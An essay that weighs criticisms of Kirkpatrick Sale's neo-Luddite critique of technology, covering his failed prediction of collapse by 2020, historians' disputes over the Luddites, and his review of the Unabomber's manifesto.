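# Criticisms of Kirkpatrick Sale's critique of technology and his forecast of collapse by 2020

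## What Sale argued, and Kevin Kelly's objections

Kirkpatrick Sale (born 1937) is an American writer who became one of the best-known opponents of modern technology in the 1990s. In *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), he defended the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery in organized raids, mainly between 1811 and 1816, and he predicted that industrial civilization would soon collapse. Kevin Kelly, then executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, interviewed him that year and bet him $1,000 that the collapse would not happen by 2020. Kelly won the bet, but much of Sale's argument does not depend on the date.

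Sale wrote about small size long before he wrote about machines. After a history of Students for a Democratic Society, the radical student group of the 1960s, he wrote *Human Scale* (1980), which argued for small institutions, and then *Dwellers in the Land* (1985), on bioregionalism. *Descriptions of books by Kirkpatrick Sale* presents bioregionalism as a society of small communities, settled around natural features such as watersheds, whose members own the land in common and look after it. Sale attacked Columbus in *The Conquest of Paradise* (1990). He also helped found the New York Green Party.

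In January 1995, Sale took a sledgehammer to a computer on stage at a forum of the magazine *Utne Reader* (Bauerlein, 1996, *The Luddites are Back*). He told Kelly that he stood before 1,500 people in New York's Town Hall, spoke for a minute and a half about how technology was destroying the living world, broke the screen with one blow and the keyboard with another, and bowed. Elon University keeps this account in its database of early predictions about the internet. Sale did not recommend smashing computers as a tactic, and he told Chepesiuk in an interview for *The Sun* that he knew nobody who believed it would slow their spread.

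### The premises

Sale never set his case out as a formal argument, but it comes down to five steps:

1. Industrial technology serves production and profit, whatever its users intend.
2. In doing so it destroys nature and breaks up communities.
3. Computers make the destruction faster.
4. A civilization that does this will collapse.
5. Smaller societies, closer to nature, can follow it.

Sale's claim about users' intentions is stronger than the familiar complaint that people misuse machines. In *The Neo-Luddites*, a chapter of the 1995 book, he took it from Jerry Mander, a critic of television, who held that every technology has built-in attributes that no user can change. Even if saints ran a nuclear power plant, it would still be large, expensive, dangerous and centralizing. The example is a good one because a reactor's size and danger do follow from what it is. Computers are a harder case,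 since the same machine can run a payroll or a seed catalogue. Sale mainly objected that corporations and bureaucracies had devised computers and were using them for production, profit and power, which is a fact about the owners. His other charge, that computers come between people and the natural world more completely than any earlier technology, fits Mander's idea better because it would apply under any owner.

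In *An Interview with Kirkpatrick Sale* (Kupfer, 1996), Sale offered a calculation to show the damage to nature. He said that North Americans, 5 percent of the world's people, use 35 to 40 percent of its resources. If another 5 percent reached the same standard of living, the two groups together would use 70 to 80 percent. At 15 percent of humanity, the figure would reach 120 percent, which for Sale meant global destruction. The calculation fails because the 35 to 40 percent can only be a share of what people now consume, not of what the Earth can supply, and the total grows when more people consume more. Whether the Earth can sustain the larger total is a serious question, but answering it requires some measure of the Earth's capacity, which Sale's figures don't include.

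Sale based his argument about communities on observation. He told Chepesiuk that online contact is remote and faceless, and that it draws people away from the church, the pub and the meeting hall, where neighbors who disagree have to work out their differences.

Sale's critique combines a moral judgment that industrial life is bad, a causal claim that technology makes it bad, and a forecast that industrial society will collapse. Each could be wrong without the others being wrong. Industrial society might last another thousand years and still give people worse lives than a village weaver had. It might collapse for reasons that have little to do with machines. Or technology might push societies in directions nobody chose, but with good results on balance, which is roughly what Kelly came to think.

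Sale's moral judgment depends on unusual values. When Chepesiuk suggested that people whose relatives were alive because of medical technology would disagree with him, Sale answered that the advances had been a disaster from an ecological point of view, because longer lives in rich countries meant more people, more lost habitat, and species dying out at three or four an hour. He counted this loss as greater than the benefit to patients, which he did not dispute. His argument gives readers who value human lives more highly no reason to agree with him.

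Sale's causal claim is the weakest of the three. He told Chepesiuk that technology drives human decisions rather than the reverse, and quoted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on the pull of a project that is "technically sweet". But he then said that such a project is sweet because somebody can profit from it. If so, the profit motive drives the decisions, and a socialist could accept most of Sale's complaints while keeping the machines. In 1996, a year after the book came out, he said the opposite in a speech to the Second Luddite Congress, a gathering of technology's critics. He named technology as the enemy and said that even corporate greed was secondary, because technology had made it possible (*Aisling* magazine printed the speech under the misspelled title *The Lubbites*). Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*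 notes that academic specialists mostly reject the idea of technology as an independent force acting on society. Their view doesn't disprove Sale's claim, but he gave little argument against it.

Sale's forecast of collapse depends on an unstated premise that people cannot repair enough of the damage they do, or find substitutes for what they destroy. If they can, they may go on damaging forests and fisheries for a very long time without a collapse. Kelly (2021) disputed this premise in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, arguing that Sale had misjudged people's capacity to deal with the problems, not the problems themselves.

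### Neo-Luddite and primitivist

A neo-Luddite is a present-day critic who rejects much of modern technology and claims the Luddites as forerunners. Chellis Glendinning, a New Mexico psychologist who published a set of neo-Luddite principles in 1990, popularized the term. In Sale's account of these principles, neo-Luddites oppose technologies that grow out of a faith in rationality, material acquisition and technical progress. They hold that all technologies are political, and they judge a technology by its effects on other living things as well as on people. Glendinning wanted to dismantle nuclear, chemical, genetic, television and computer technologies. Sale gladly accepted the label, but he defined it in terms of milder demands. In the interview with Chepesiuk, he said that a neo-Luddite sees technology as the principal threat to a sane society and to the planet, and wants people to assess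 it and, where appropriate, resist it.

Primitivism goes further, holding that civilization itself is the mistake and that small, pre-industrial or tribal societies are better. Sale's primitivism varied over the years, and in 1995 it was only partial. In remarks recorded by Elon University, he reminded Kelly that the Luddites worked with machines themselves. He also praised the Amish, the American religious communities that accept some technologies and refuse others, for judging technologies by their effect on family and community. He agreed with Kupfer that his books pointed back toward a "tribal" existence, by which he meant small-scale, communitarian and nature-based. Yet in the same conversation he said that Western civilization needed to be dispensed with.

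Over the years, Sale moved the original error back in time. He blamed the industrial revolution when he spoke to Kupfer, and the scientific revolution, about five hundred years ago, when he spoke to Chepesiuk. In *After Eden*, published in 2006, he placed the error some 70,000 years ago, when people in Africa began to hunt big game, according to Duke University Press' page for the book. He now held up *Homo erectus* as the species that lived in harmony with nature, according to Resurgence's review of the book, *Survival Strategies*. By the time he talked to Turner (2007), in *Apostle of Catastrophe*, about the "hideousness of civilization", he easily met the definition of a primitivist. Such an early date is hard to reconcile with his 1995 argument, because if hunters with spears had already cut themselves off from nature, steam engines and computers may have deepened that separation but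 did not start it.

### The program in *The Nation*

Sale published his program for resistance in the magazine *The Nation* on June 5, 1995, under the title "Setting Limits on Technology"; *A note about Luddism* (2004) reprints part of it. Elon University preserves a longer extract, which sets out seven lessons from the Luddites. Several restate his general view that technologies are never neutral, that industrialism always brings upheaval, and that only people who have served an apprenticeship to nature can be trusted with machines (a maxim he borrowed from the critic Herbert Read). Sale argued that the state will always defend industrialism, so revolt is futile and reform ineffectual, but that resistance is still possible and necessary. He thought it should force the harms of technology into public debate and rest on a shared and carefully worked-out philosophy.

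The practical part of Sale's argument is a set of questions to ask about any new machine. What is it for? What problem is so great that it needs this solution? Will it concentrate power or disperse it, and will it strengthen or weaken people's sense of their own worth? Can society at large afford it? These are sensible questions even for someone who rejects everything else in Sale's book. They also allow for the possibility that a machine is acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with his view that a technology carries its makers' purposes into every use.

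A larger difficulty is that Sale provided no means of acting on the answers. He wanted communities to decide such things democratically, and gave Chepesiuk the example of a town that turns down a CAT scanner and opens a clinic for preventive medicine. But he also thought reform was ineffectual, and he did not explain how the town would get that power. His own book lists successful campaigns, which suggests he was too gloomy about reform. Opponents stopped the American supersonic airliner, the supercollider (a giant particle accelerator) and a dam in the Grand Canyon, and helped to hold back nuclear power, all within the system he called unreformable. He did not expect many more such victories, so he relied on collapse to bring the changes he thought politics could not. "My optimism is based on the certainty that this civilization will collapse," he told Kelly, in another of the passages at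 Elon University.

### Decentralized technology

Kelly's main objection in 1995 drew on his recent book *Out of Control* (1994), which was about machines and networks that work on biological principles. He said Sale was criticizing industrial technology just as it was going out of date. In Kelly's view, centralization, uniformity, regularity and passivity fairly described the 1950s, but newer technology was decentralized and interactive and, in the text held by Elon University, "plays on differences". His model was nature, which is both dependable and surprising, and he saw no reason why manufacturing could not be both. He argued that people given the choice would take technology and civilization, and that the Luddites would be left behind.

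Sale replied that the technology exists to make production, consumption and distribution uniform, including the distribution of "so-called information". In the exchange at Elon University, he allowed that one might find "nuggets of the contrary" in it, but said they did not change the nature of the industrial system. He made the same argument to Kupfer about the phrase "post-industrial", which he thought deceptive because an industry that has replaced its smokestacks with glass-walled offices and computers is still an industry.

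Kelly and Sale were partly addressing different questions. Kelly was describing how the new machines work and what they produce, while Sale was describing the purpose of the whole arrangement, and a company can sell a million different things for one reason. Kelly's objection therefore does not apply to Sale's premise about profit, but it does apply to his claim about uniformity, which he stated plainly. Sale's defense also makes that claim impossible to test with evidence, because if every counterexample is a nugget, no number of them could count against him.

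The history of computing since 1995 partly supports both men. Kelly was right about the products. Anyone with a phone can publish to the world, volunteers write Wikipedia and much of the software that runs the internet, and no two people see the same news feed. But ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing, Apple and Google supply the operating systems for most of its phones, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. Even the variety often benefits large companies. Feeds differ from person to person largely because companies earn more from advertising that way, and the free software that volunteers write runs in the largest firms' data centers. This concentration fits Sale's view but does not prove his premise. The same servers carry a nonprofit encyclopedia and a commercial shop, so the concentration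 may owe more to economies of scale and weak competition law than to anything inherent in computers.

### Kelly's later argument

Kelly returned to the critics of technology in *The Unabomber Was Right*, a 2009 essay on his blog The Technium that he reworked as a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010). His chief target was Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, but he counted Sale among those who had refined the idea of civilization as a disease. Yet he had moved a long way toward Sale's causal claim. He conceded that technology as a whole, which he calls the technium, has tendencies of its own that no one chose, and that devices that start out optional, such as the car, become hard to live without once enough people have them.

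Every new technology closes some options and opens others. Kelly disagreed with technology's critics because he thought the options gained outweigh those lost. As evidence, he pointed to young people in the hills of Laos, Cameroon or Bolivia, who know what a village offers in family, community and clean air but leave for the city anyway because it gives them more choices. Critics can answer that the system has brainwashed them, but Kelly replied that people who grew up in poverty on a mountainside had not been.

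Robin Hanson, an economist friendlier to technology than Sale, gave a better answer in "What Tech Wants", his review of Kelly's book on Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that choices which benefit each person can add up to a loss for everyone. If everyone in a theater stands up to see better, nobody sees better and everyone is left standing. Air pollution works in a similar way. Migration therefore shows that the city is better for each migrant, given what everyone else is doing, but not whether the whole movement is for the best. Hanson himself believed that the gains had outweighed such harms. He added that better technology has reliably made people richer only in the last few hundred years, and that farming seems to have made them poorer. The point about farming supports Sale's argument in *After Eden*, but the recent gains weaken his 1995 argument, which was a complaint about the same centuries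 in which they occurred. Kelly himself concluded in the book that technology comes out ahead, "but not by much".

Kelly also objected that the critics have nothing desirable to put in civilization's place. Anarcho-primitivists, who want to do away with both the state and civilization, write at length about bringing down power lines but hardly at all about life afterward, and he noted that they do so on fast computers. The Technium essay describes Sale railing against the machine from a Manhattan brownstone. The jibe is fair but proves little, and Sale had already admitted to Chepesiuk that he used a typewriter and a telephone and that computers produced his books. Sale also had an alternative in mind, having written a book about watershed communities. Kelly's objection about population is harder to answer, because a world of foragers, he wrote, could feed only a fraction of the people now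 alive, so collapse would kill billions, most of them in cities. Sale's communities would presumably farm and so could feed more people, but he was counting on collapse to make way for them. About the deaths, he told Chepesiuk only that he hoped the unraveling would not destroy the human species.

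## Objections to Sale's account of the Luddites

Sale used the Luddites as a historical precedent for his critique of technology. If working people who saw industrial society arrive had rejected it, then his own rejection was more than personal taste. Most of his critics agreed that the Luddites were not fools, but disagreed with him about what the Luddites wanted.

### What the Luddites did

The raids began in Nottinghamshire, where people knitted stockings at home on hand-powered frames. On November 4, 1811, men with blackened faces broke into the house of a master weaver named Hollingsworth and smashed half a dozen of his frames. When they returned six nights later, guards fatally shot one of them, the weaver John Westley. The others broke down the door, destroyed the remaining frames and burned the house. Reece, who retells the episode in a favorable review of Sale's book for the environmental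 journal *The Trumpeter*, points out that the raiders chose a house even though the region had steam-powered mills.

The Luddites issued letters and proclamations in the name of "General Ludd", an invented leader. His name may come from a Leicester boy who perhaps smashed a knitting machine about twenty years earlier.

The movement spread to Derbyshire, Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire, and its targets changed with the local trade. Nottinghamshire knitters broke lace frames and the wide frames that made "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a sheet of knitted cloth. In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled men who finished woolen cloth by hand, attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that did the same work. Crowds in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked power looms.

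Parliament made frame breaking a capital crime in 1812, although Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. The government sent 12,000 soldiers and many spies against the Luddites. *The short inspiring reign of King Ludd* (Shannon, 1996) reports that up to 40 Luddites died in action and that the courts hanged 24, transported 37 to Australia and imprisoned 24. *Questioning Progress*, a Christianity Today essay sympathetic to Sale, estimates that the Luddites destroyed about £100,000 worth of frames, mills and houses and that the government spent roughly fifteen times as much to stop them. The main wave of attacks lasted little more than a year, with smaller outbreaks until 1816.

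### Sale's thesis

Sale argued that the Luddites were defending a communal and largely non-market way of life against industrialism itself, and not just their wages against particular machines. In his account, textile families combed, spun and wove at home, and had a garden and a few animals to fall back on when work was slack. Masters and journeymen dealt with each other under customs based on mutual aid and fair prices, and by those customs any innovation imposed by outsiders was condemned. The steam-powered factory, which Sale dated from about 1785, broke up this way of life. He wrote that the workers' grievance "never was just the machinery", because the machines stood for forces beyond their control that were taking away their livelihoods.

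Sale did not claim that the old life was idyllic. According to Reece, he admitted that weavers often worked in damp and crowded rooms, that children started work early, and that men generally ruled the household. Sale also wrote that the cottage weaver depended on merchants for supplies and sales, and was therefore part of an "outworker proletariat" before the power loom was perfected. This last admission damages the thesis, because it shows that the weavers' villages, though they may well have been communal, were hardly non-market. The wool and cotton trades supplied most of England's exports, so the families in them depended on a market that reached overseas, even if they grew some of their own food.

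Sale's figures also put most of the mechanization after the revolt. Britain had an estimated 2,400 steam-powered textile looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and more than 100,000 a decade later. His title, *Rebels Against the Future*, implies that the Luddites saw this coming. Perhaps some did, but men who smashed hand frames in a master weaver's house may have been fighting only about the machines already in use.

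### Mokyr's review

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, reviewed the book for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, under the title *Man Vs. Machine*. He distinguished people harmed by a new machine from people who oppose machines on principle. Almost every invention harms someone, he argued, because workers cannot exchange an obsolete skill for a new one without loss. A cropper who tries to stop the gig mill, by law or by force, is therefore acting rationally, even if the country as a whole gains from cheaper cloth. Mokyr counted Ruskin, Ellul, Glendinning and Sale among the ideologues, who have little of their own to lose. In the journal article *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, he similarly divided resistance to technology between vested interests and intellectuals.

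Mokyr conceded to the ideologues that new techniques carry unknown risks, as thalidomide and asbestos did, and that the early factories polluted the air without paying for it. But he objected that Sale had attributed an ideologue's beliefs to a group of victims. The historian William McNeill had made a similar charge in 1990 against Sale's book on Columbus, in which he thought Sale picked from the record whatever suited twentieth-century purposes.

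Mokyr found no explicit ideology in Sale's own narrative of the riots, which fills about two-thirds of the book. The rioters cared about specific, local grievances and belonged to a tradition of machine breaking that went back to the seventeenth century. He thought it untenable to present them as "industrial Jacobins", a reference to the radicals of the French Revolution.

Mokyr also called the environmental part of Sale's story anachronistic. Sale had described the damage that industry did to English plants and animals, and had argued that the Luddites reminded their contemporaries of it. A 2003 American Scientist review of Nicols Fox's *Against the Machine*, which adopts Sale's reading, came to the same conclusion: if the weavers and knitters saw themselves as defenders of wilderness, "they left no record of that commitment". The lack of a record is significant because the Luddites left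 plenty of writing. Publishers Weekly's notice of *Writings of the Luddites*, an edition of these texts by the English professor Kevin Binfield, mentions appeals for higher wages, demands for an end to labor-saving machinery, death threats to employers, and songs.

Mokyr's last argument was that Sale's society of mutually supportive neighbors had never existed. Long before the Industrial Revolution, the English poor had depended on the poor laws, under which each parish taxed property to support its own poor. Mokyr added that the factory had not destroyed mutual aid, citing research by Lynne Kiesling that found Lancashire cotton workers in the 1860s did all they could for relatives and neighbors in need. Kiesling's finding is more damaging to Sale. Reliance on the poor laws shows that help from neighbors was not enough, but parish relief was itself a local obligation, and Sale could have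 counted it as part of the communal order he admired. He cannot so easily explain mutual aid among factory workers, because his argument depends on the factory having destroyed it.

Mokyr conceded more than his tone suggests. Between 1811 and 1813, bad harvests, war and blockade brought misery and unemployment to the whole country, and he thought it was not irrational for workers to blame the machines. He also wrote that the riots seem to have slowed the industry's modernization in Nottinghamshire. Sale had also remarked that stocking-making became "among the most backward in the country", and Mokyr asked whether Sale considered that a good outcome. A knitter who kept his trade for another ten years probably thought it was, but workers who protect their trade in this way fit Mokyr's description of the Luddites better than Sale's.

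### Politics and bargaining

Mokyr went too far when he wrote that politics was "only remotely involved" in machine breaking. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), argued that Luddism came close to insurrection and the workers were resisting the loss of laws and customs that had long protected their trades. Shannon lists the signs that alarmed the government: secret oaths, military drill, the presence of Irish exiles and followers of Thomas Paine, and street celebrations after an assassin killed the prime minister in 1812. Some of this evidence came from spies and frightened magistrates, who had reasons to exaggerate, and historians still disagree about how much of it to believe.

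The Luddites' own writings are a better guide, and they give Sale some support. Binfield found that the writers in Yorkshire moved quickly from resisting machines to resisting the whole political and economic system, according to the British Society for Literature and Science's *Binfield, Kevin (ed), Writings of the Luddites* (2017). They did so more often in the language of moral outrage than in the slogans of Paine or the French Revolution. This is close to Sale's point that the grievance was larger than the machinery. But it does not amount to a rejection of industrialism, since people can hate an economic system for its wages, prices and the power it gives employers. The movement also had no single program. Christianity Today, which otherwise follows Sale closely, says that most Luddites hoped Parliament would help them. According to Publishers Weekly, Binfield wanted to rescue the Luddites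 from both Marxist historians and "latter-day technophobes", a label that fits Sale well enough.

Eric Hobsbawm's essay "The Machine Breakers" (1952) is a stronger objection to Sale's account than Mokyr's review. Hobsbawm described machine breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal, so workers put pressure on an employer by threatening his property, often without any special hostility to the machine. The clearest case is Nottinghamshire, where the stocking frame was more than two hundred years old by 1811 and the knitters earned their living on it. They objected to low piece rates, untrained labor and the shoddy goods that some employers made on wide frames. Hobsbawm's explanation works less well in Yorkshire, where the croppers wanted to get rid of the new finishing machines. But if it holds at least for Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, many of the first Luddites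 were not opposing machinery.

Thompson and Hobsbawm defended the Luddites decades before Sale did, but Sale told Kupfer that hardly anyone before him had studied them favorably, and that the two other books on them, both written in England, treated them as foolish and misguided. Shannon observes that Sale stays close to Thompson on the cruelty of the state and the value of resistance. Sale's own contribution was to read the Luddites as anti-industrial, and he had the least evidence for this.

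Later writers have moved further from that reading. According to the publisher's summary of *Against Technology* (2006), by the literary scholar Steven E. Jones, angry textile workers became romantic emblems of a simple life that had not been their goal. Jones's subject is the whole neo-Luddite tradition, and he allowed for some continuity of belief, as McKusick noted in *Steven E. Jones. Against Technology* (2007). Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) retells the history of the original Luddites and draws parallels with present-day technology companies. According to RIT's *There's no shame being Luddite*, Merchant shows that the Luddites resisted how entrepreneurs used automation, not technology itself.

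American Scientist adds that the Luddites and Fox's neo-Luddites opposed different machines. The Luddites attacked capital goods and wanted to change the terms of their employment, while Fox's neo-Luddites mostly dislike household goods such as televisions, refrigerators and telephones. This objection only partly applies to Sale, who did write about work and claimed that 40 percent of Americans had "disposable" jobs. But he also wanted readers to see the opponents of pesticides and nuclear power as the Luddites' heirs, and those campaigns have little to do with how anyone earns a living.

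### The left's objection

Socialist reviewers liked the book, but their objection to it was nearly the opposite of Mokyr's. Gorman (1995), writing in the *Industrial Worker*, the newspaper of a radical American union, praised Sale for correcting a history written by the Luddites' enemies. He thought the chapters on neo-Luddites were the most useful part, but he found the title misleading because the Luddites were rebelling against *a* future, one they had never voted for. He supported this by quoting Sale on an economy in which "those who controlled capital were able to do almost anything they wished".

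Gorman mainly criticized Sale's views on tactics. Sale saw little value in mass action, yet many of the successes he cited, including those in France and India, had depended on it. Gorman thought that Sale preferred individual resistance based on old spiritual traditions, like those of the Amish, but had not explained how people without such a tradition could acquire one.

Some of Gorman's praise was too trusting. He wrote that industrialization made a third of England's people destitute, and that among them 57 percent of children died before the age of five and a laborer's life expectancy fell to 18. Those numbers resemble the ones that reformers published in the 1840s for workers in Manchester and similar towns. The slums were real, but less than a third of the country lived in them, and life expectancy in England as a whole was then about forty.

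Shannon, in the Australian socialist paper *Green Left*, was as sympathetic to the Luddites but more critical of Sale. He agreed that the revolt was justified and, for a time, successful. Many employers raised wages or put off buying new machines, and relief for the unemployed increased. But he argued that Sale's own evidence contradicts his thesis. In one letter, Luddites objected to "machinery hurtful to commonality", not to all machinery. The raiders also spared machines that put nobody out of work and machines whose owners paid a fair rate. Shannon concluded that the harm came from capitalist ownership, and that labor-saving machines would improve life in a society that produced for need.

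The spared machines are the best evidence any of these critics offered against Sale's account. People who opposed industrialism itself would have had little reason to spare a frame because its owner paid well. Sale was fond of the phrase about commonality. He could rightly reply that harm to the community is the test he wanted to apply to new technology, but a machine can pass that test.

Shannon's own theory is weaker than his criticism. He claimed that nuclear power suits capitalism and that bicycles and renewable energy suit socialism. Yet the Soviet Union built dozens of reactors, including those at Chernobyl, and private companies sell millions of bicycles and solar panels. The Soviet state also drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. These cases support Sale's view that industrial production destroys nature no matter who owns it.

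Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) shows that a Marxist can oppose the machines. Mueller treats workplace technology as a weapon in the struggle between employers and workers, which gives workers a reason to resist the machines themselves as well as to bargain over who owns them. This brings him closer to Sale than Shannon is, although he is concerned with control over work rather than the fate of civilization.

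### Bookchin and primitivism

Before Sale's book on the Luddites appeared, the anarchist Murray Bookchin was already arguing with Sale's allies, the deep ecologists, who hold that other forms of life have value apart from their usefulness to humans. Bookchin had founded social ecology, a school of thought that traces the destruction of nature to the domination of some people by others. In *The Crisis in the Ecology Movement*, published in his newsletter, Bookchin (1988) complained that phrases like "industrial society" conceal capitalism. He argued that technology mostly magnifies a social problem, and that an economy in which firms must grow or die will devour the natural world however small the population. American capitalism had wiped out some 40 million bison before the country had 100 million people.

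Bookchin named Sale only once, as one of deep ecology's "religious acolytes". The quarrel soon reached *The Nation*, among other magazines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ecology's Family Feud*. Sale still read and commented on parts of the manuscript of Bookchin and Dave Foreman's *Defending the Earth*. The book grew out of a public conversation in 1989 between Bookchin and Foreman, a founder of Earth First!.

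Bookchin's fullest attack on primitivism, *Social Anarchism or Lifestyle Anarchism* (1995), targets David Watson, who wrote as George Bradford, and John Zerzan, but one part of its argument applies to Sale as well. Bookchin pointed out that settlers had already deforested much of North America with axes, horse-drawn wagons and plows before the railroads arrived, and that Southern planters relied on slaves largely because no machine existed to plant and pick cotton. He accepted that some technologies, such as nuclear reactors and huge dams, had been harmful almost from the beginning, but argued that the market had done enormous damage without them. The American frontier is a problem for Sale because people ruined land there under capitalism without industrial machinery, much as the Aral Sea is a problem for Shannon because industrial planning ruined it without capitalists.

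Another part of the book is about the supposed happiness of foragers. Bookchin relied on the anthropologist Edwin Wilmsen, who found that the San people of the Kalahari, a favorite example of contented hunter-gatherers, had herded, farmed and traded for centuries before outside economic changes reduced them to foraging. The San lived about thirty years on average. The Yuquí of Bolivia, who had almost no tools and could not make fire, kept hereditary slaves. Other anthropologists dispute Wilmsen's history of the San, but the Yuquí alone show that simple technology does not guarantee equality.

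None of this applies to Sale's position in 1995, when he was defending weavers. It does apply in part to his 2006 book, *After Eden*. Bookchin argued that early hunters may have helped drive the mammoths to extinction, but by then Sale also blamed big-game hunting. They differ about *Homo erectus*, Sale's model of harmony with nature. Bookchin cited the remains of forty individuals with fatal head injuries as a sign of slaughter. That evidence is weak, because later researchers have attributed much of the bone damage at the main Chinese site to hyenas. Still, the absence of proven massacres is little reason to take *Homo erectus* as a guide to living well.

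Watson answered Bookchin in his book *Beyond Bookchin*. In an excerpt (Watson and Welzer), he accuses Bookchin of confusing Luddite criticism with the views of the very few people who want to return to the Stone Age. He says that even a drastic reduction in late twentieth-century technology would not mean living by the digging stick and the bow. This is a fair defense of *Rebels Against the Future*, but it became harder to use for Sale after he wrote *After Eden*.

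### Sale's answer

Sale answered the charge of nostalgia in 1996, telling Kupfer that the Luddites "did not want to turn the clock back". He said they wanted to keep the life they had and objected to being forced into factories, onto machines they could not control, or out of self-sufficient villages into dependence on the city. He added that a modern Luddite would also hold on to certain things from the past.

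In the same interview, Sale also said that corporations are evil by nature, even when the people in them are good, because a corporation survives by using up the earth's resources as fast and as profitably as it can. This view is close to Bookchin's, and it makes the accusation that Sale ignored capitalism look unfair, though elsewhere that year he ranked corporate greed second to technology.

Sale's answer about the Luddites concedes much of his thesis. A worker who refuses to let an employer force him onto a machine he cannot control is objecting to the force and the lack of control, which is what Shannon said the fight was about. Sale himself wrote the speech about village self-sufficiency that he attributed to the Luddites. In the letters in Binfield's collection, they ask for better wages and the removal of particular machines.

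Sale does have a case against Mokyr, who treated a skill as an investment that a new machine makes worthless. That leaves out much of what a home weaver stood to lose. Sale described people working at their own pace, with family helping, amid songs and gossip. A weaver could fight to keep this way of working, as well as his wages, without having an opinion about industrial civilization.

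## Sale and the Unabomber's manifesto

Like Sale, Ted Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society. He resigned as an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley in 1969 and later moved to a cabin in Montana, where he lived alone. Between 1978 and 1995, he killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs, many of which he mailed to scientists and business executives. The FBI called him the Unabomber because universities and airlines were his early targets. In 1995, while Sale was promoting his book about the Luddites, Kaczynski sent *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* a 35,000-word manifesto called *Industrial Society and Its Future* and offered to end the bombings if they published it.

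The FBI asked Sale, who had no part in the crimes, and others to read the manuscript. He reviewed it for *The Nation* under the title "Is There Method in His Madness?", and the article reached newsstands just as the two newspapers published the manifesto on September 19, 1995. Kaczynski's brother David read the manifesto and began to suspect him, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski the following April. *The Nation* recounted these events and reprinted a passage from the review in *April 3, 1996* (2015).

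Sale advised the newspapers to publish, although some media critics warned against giving in to a terrorist, according to Poynter (2015). He argued that publication would probably prevent more deaths and that editors need not fear the manifesto's effect as propaganda. He called it "a woodenly written term paper", repetitive and badly argued, that would put most readers to sleep. His advice came too late to affect the decision, but he was right that publication would prevent more deaths. *Unabomber Arrested* (Maclean's, 1996) made the same point after David Kaczynski's suspicions led to the arrest. Sale underestimated readers' interest, however. An unauthorized edition made the best-seller lists, according to Bauerlein, and the manifesto has since appeared in translation in more than a dozen languages.

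### Where Sale agreed with Kaczynski

Sale accepted most of the manifesto's diagnosis of industrial society, which a reader can do without accepting its call for revolution, its idea of what should follow, or Kaczynski's violence. He wrote that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views", and he called the central claim, that industrialism has been a disaster for humanity, "absolutely crucial". Bauerlein thought Kaczynski could have taken some of his points directly from Sale's books, but she named ten other writers who could have supplied them.

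Kaczynski and Sale opposed industrial technology for different reasons. Kaczynski believed that people evolved to need what he called the power process, which means setting goals that take real effort and reaching enough of them. Finding food and shelter once met this need. Industry has made survival easy, so people turn to "surrogate activities" such as sport, hobbies and scientific research, which Kaczynski thought could never fully satisfy them. He also argued that modern society "oversocializes" people by training them to suppress anger and other natural impulses. He was therefore most concerned with psychological harm, while Sale was mainly concerned with nature and communities.

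Sale noticed the difference and complained that Kaczynski had little grasp of ecology and never mentioned the likelihood that industrial society would collapse by itself. David Watson, one of the anarchists Bookchin had attacked, corrected Sale on both points in Fifth Estate's *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996), which he signed T. Fulano. Kaczynski had said near the beginning of the manifesto that environmental damage was important but outside his subject, and he returned to the damage several times. He also discussed whether the system might collapse by itself.

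Sale agreed with Kaczynski that reform cannot change the direction of a society, and said he "might even agree" that revolution is sometimes necessary, but he could not tell what kind of revolution Kaczynski wanted. Kaczynski repeatedly said that a revolution need not be violent and might consist of a gradual change in attitudes. But he also recommended spreading instability and smashing what was left of the system, and he took the French and Russian revolutions as models. Sale's criticism is fair, but his own program in the same magazine had a similar gap.

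Sale and Kaczynski both wanted people to live in small groups after industrial society ended. Kaczynski wanted these groups to be very small and independent, with tools no more advanced than a water wheel or a blacksmith's work. Sale wanted his communities to be democratic, but Kaczynski had no such interest in equality and dismissed campaigns for social justice as a leftist distraction. Watson compared Kaczynski's idea of freedom to Robinson Crusoe's and thought he was almost protesting against society as such. Sale did not object to society itself and wanted closer communities.

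Sale rejected the bombings. When Chepesiuk asked him what the Luddites could still teach, he said that they had the public's support while they attacked machines and began to lose it when they attacked people. This tactical reason would not deter someone who expected killing to work. Sale's forecast gave him a further reason, since a person who is certain that civilization will collapse has no need to bomb it. Kaczynski, who was less confident, feared that the system might survive by engineering human beings to fit it, so he wanted revolutionaries to destroy it first. Anyone who shares Sale's diagnosis but doubts his forecast therefore needs another objection to violence, such as the ordinary belief that murder is wrong, which does not come from Sale's theory of technology.

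### Postrel's objection

Less than a week after Sale's review appeared, Virginia Postrel, then the editor of *Reason*, attacked it in *Unabomber* (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Sale had called the manifesto "a statement of a rational and serious man". Postrel answered that it was the statement of a monster whose cause was as monstrous as his murders, and she called the bomber "the violent arm of Sale's movement of resistance". Kaczynski had ridiculed the idea that curiosity drives scientific work such as classifying a new species of beetle, and looked forward to a time when few technical books would survive. Postrel believed that anyone who opposes progress attacks the hope that people can understand the world and improve their lives. She found the same attitude in *Rebels Against the Future*, where Sale quotes the philosopher George Grant on the "darkness" produced by the West's long effort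 to overcome chance.

Postrel granted that a person can share a terrorist's philosophy without endorsing terrorism. Her main objection is to the philosophy itself, so it would apply to Sale even if Kaczynski had never built a bomb. The objection has some force, because within a year Sale was blaming the scientific revolution for the modern world's troubles. But she treated opposition to machines as opposition to knowledge, when someone can want a town to refuse a CAT scanner and still be glad that a biologist has classified the beetle.

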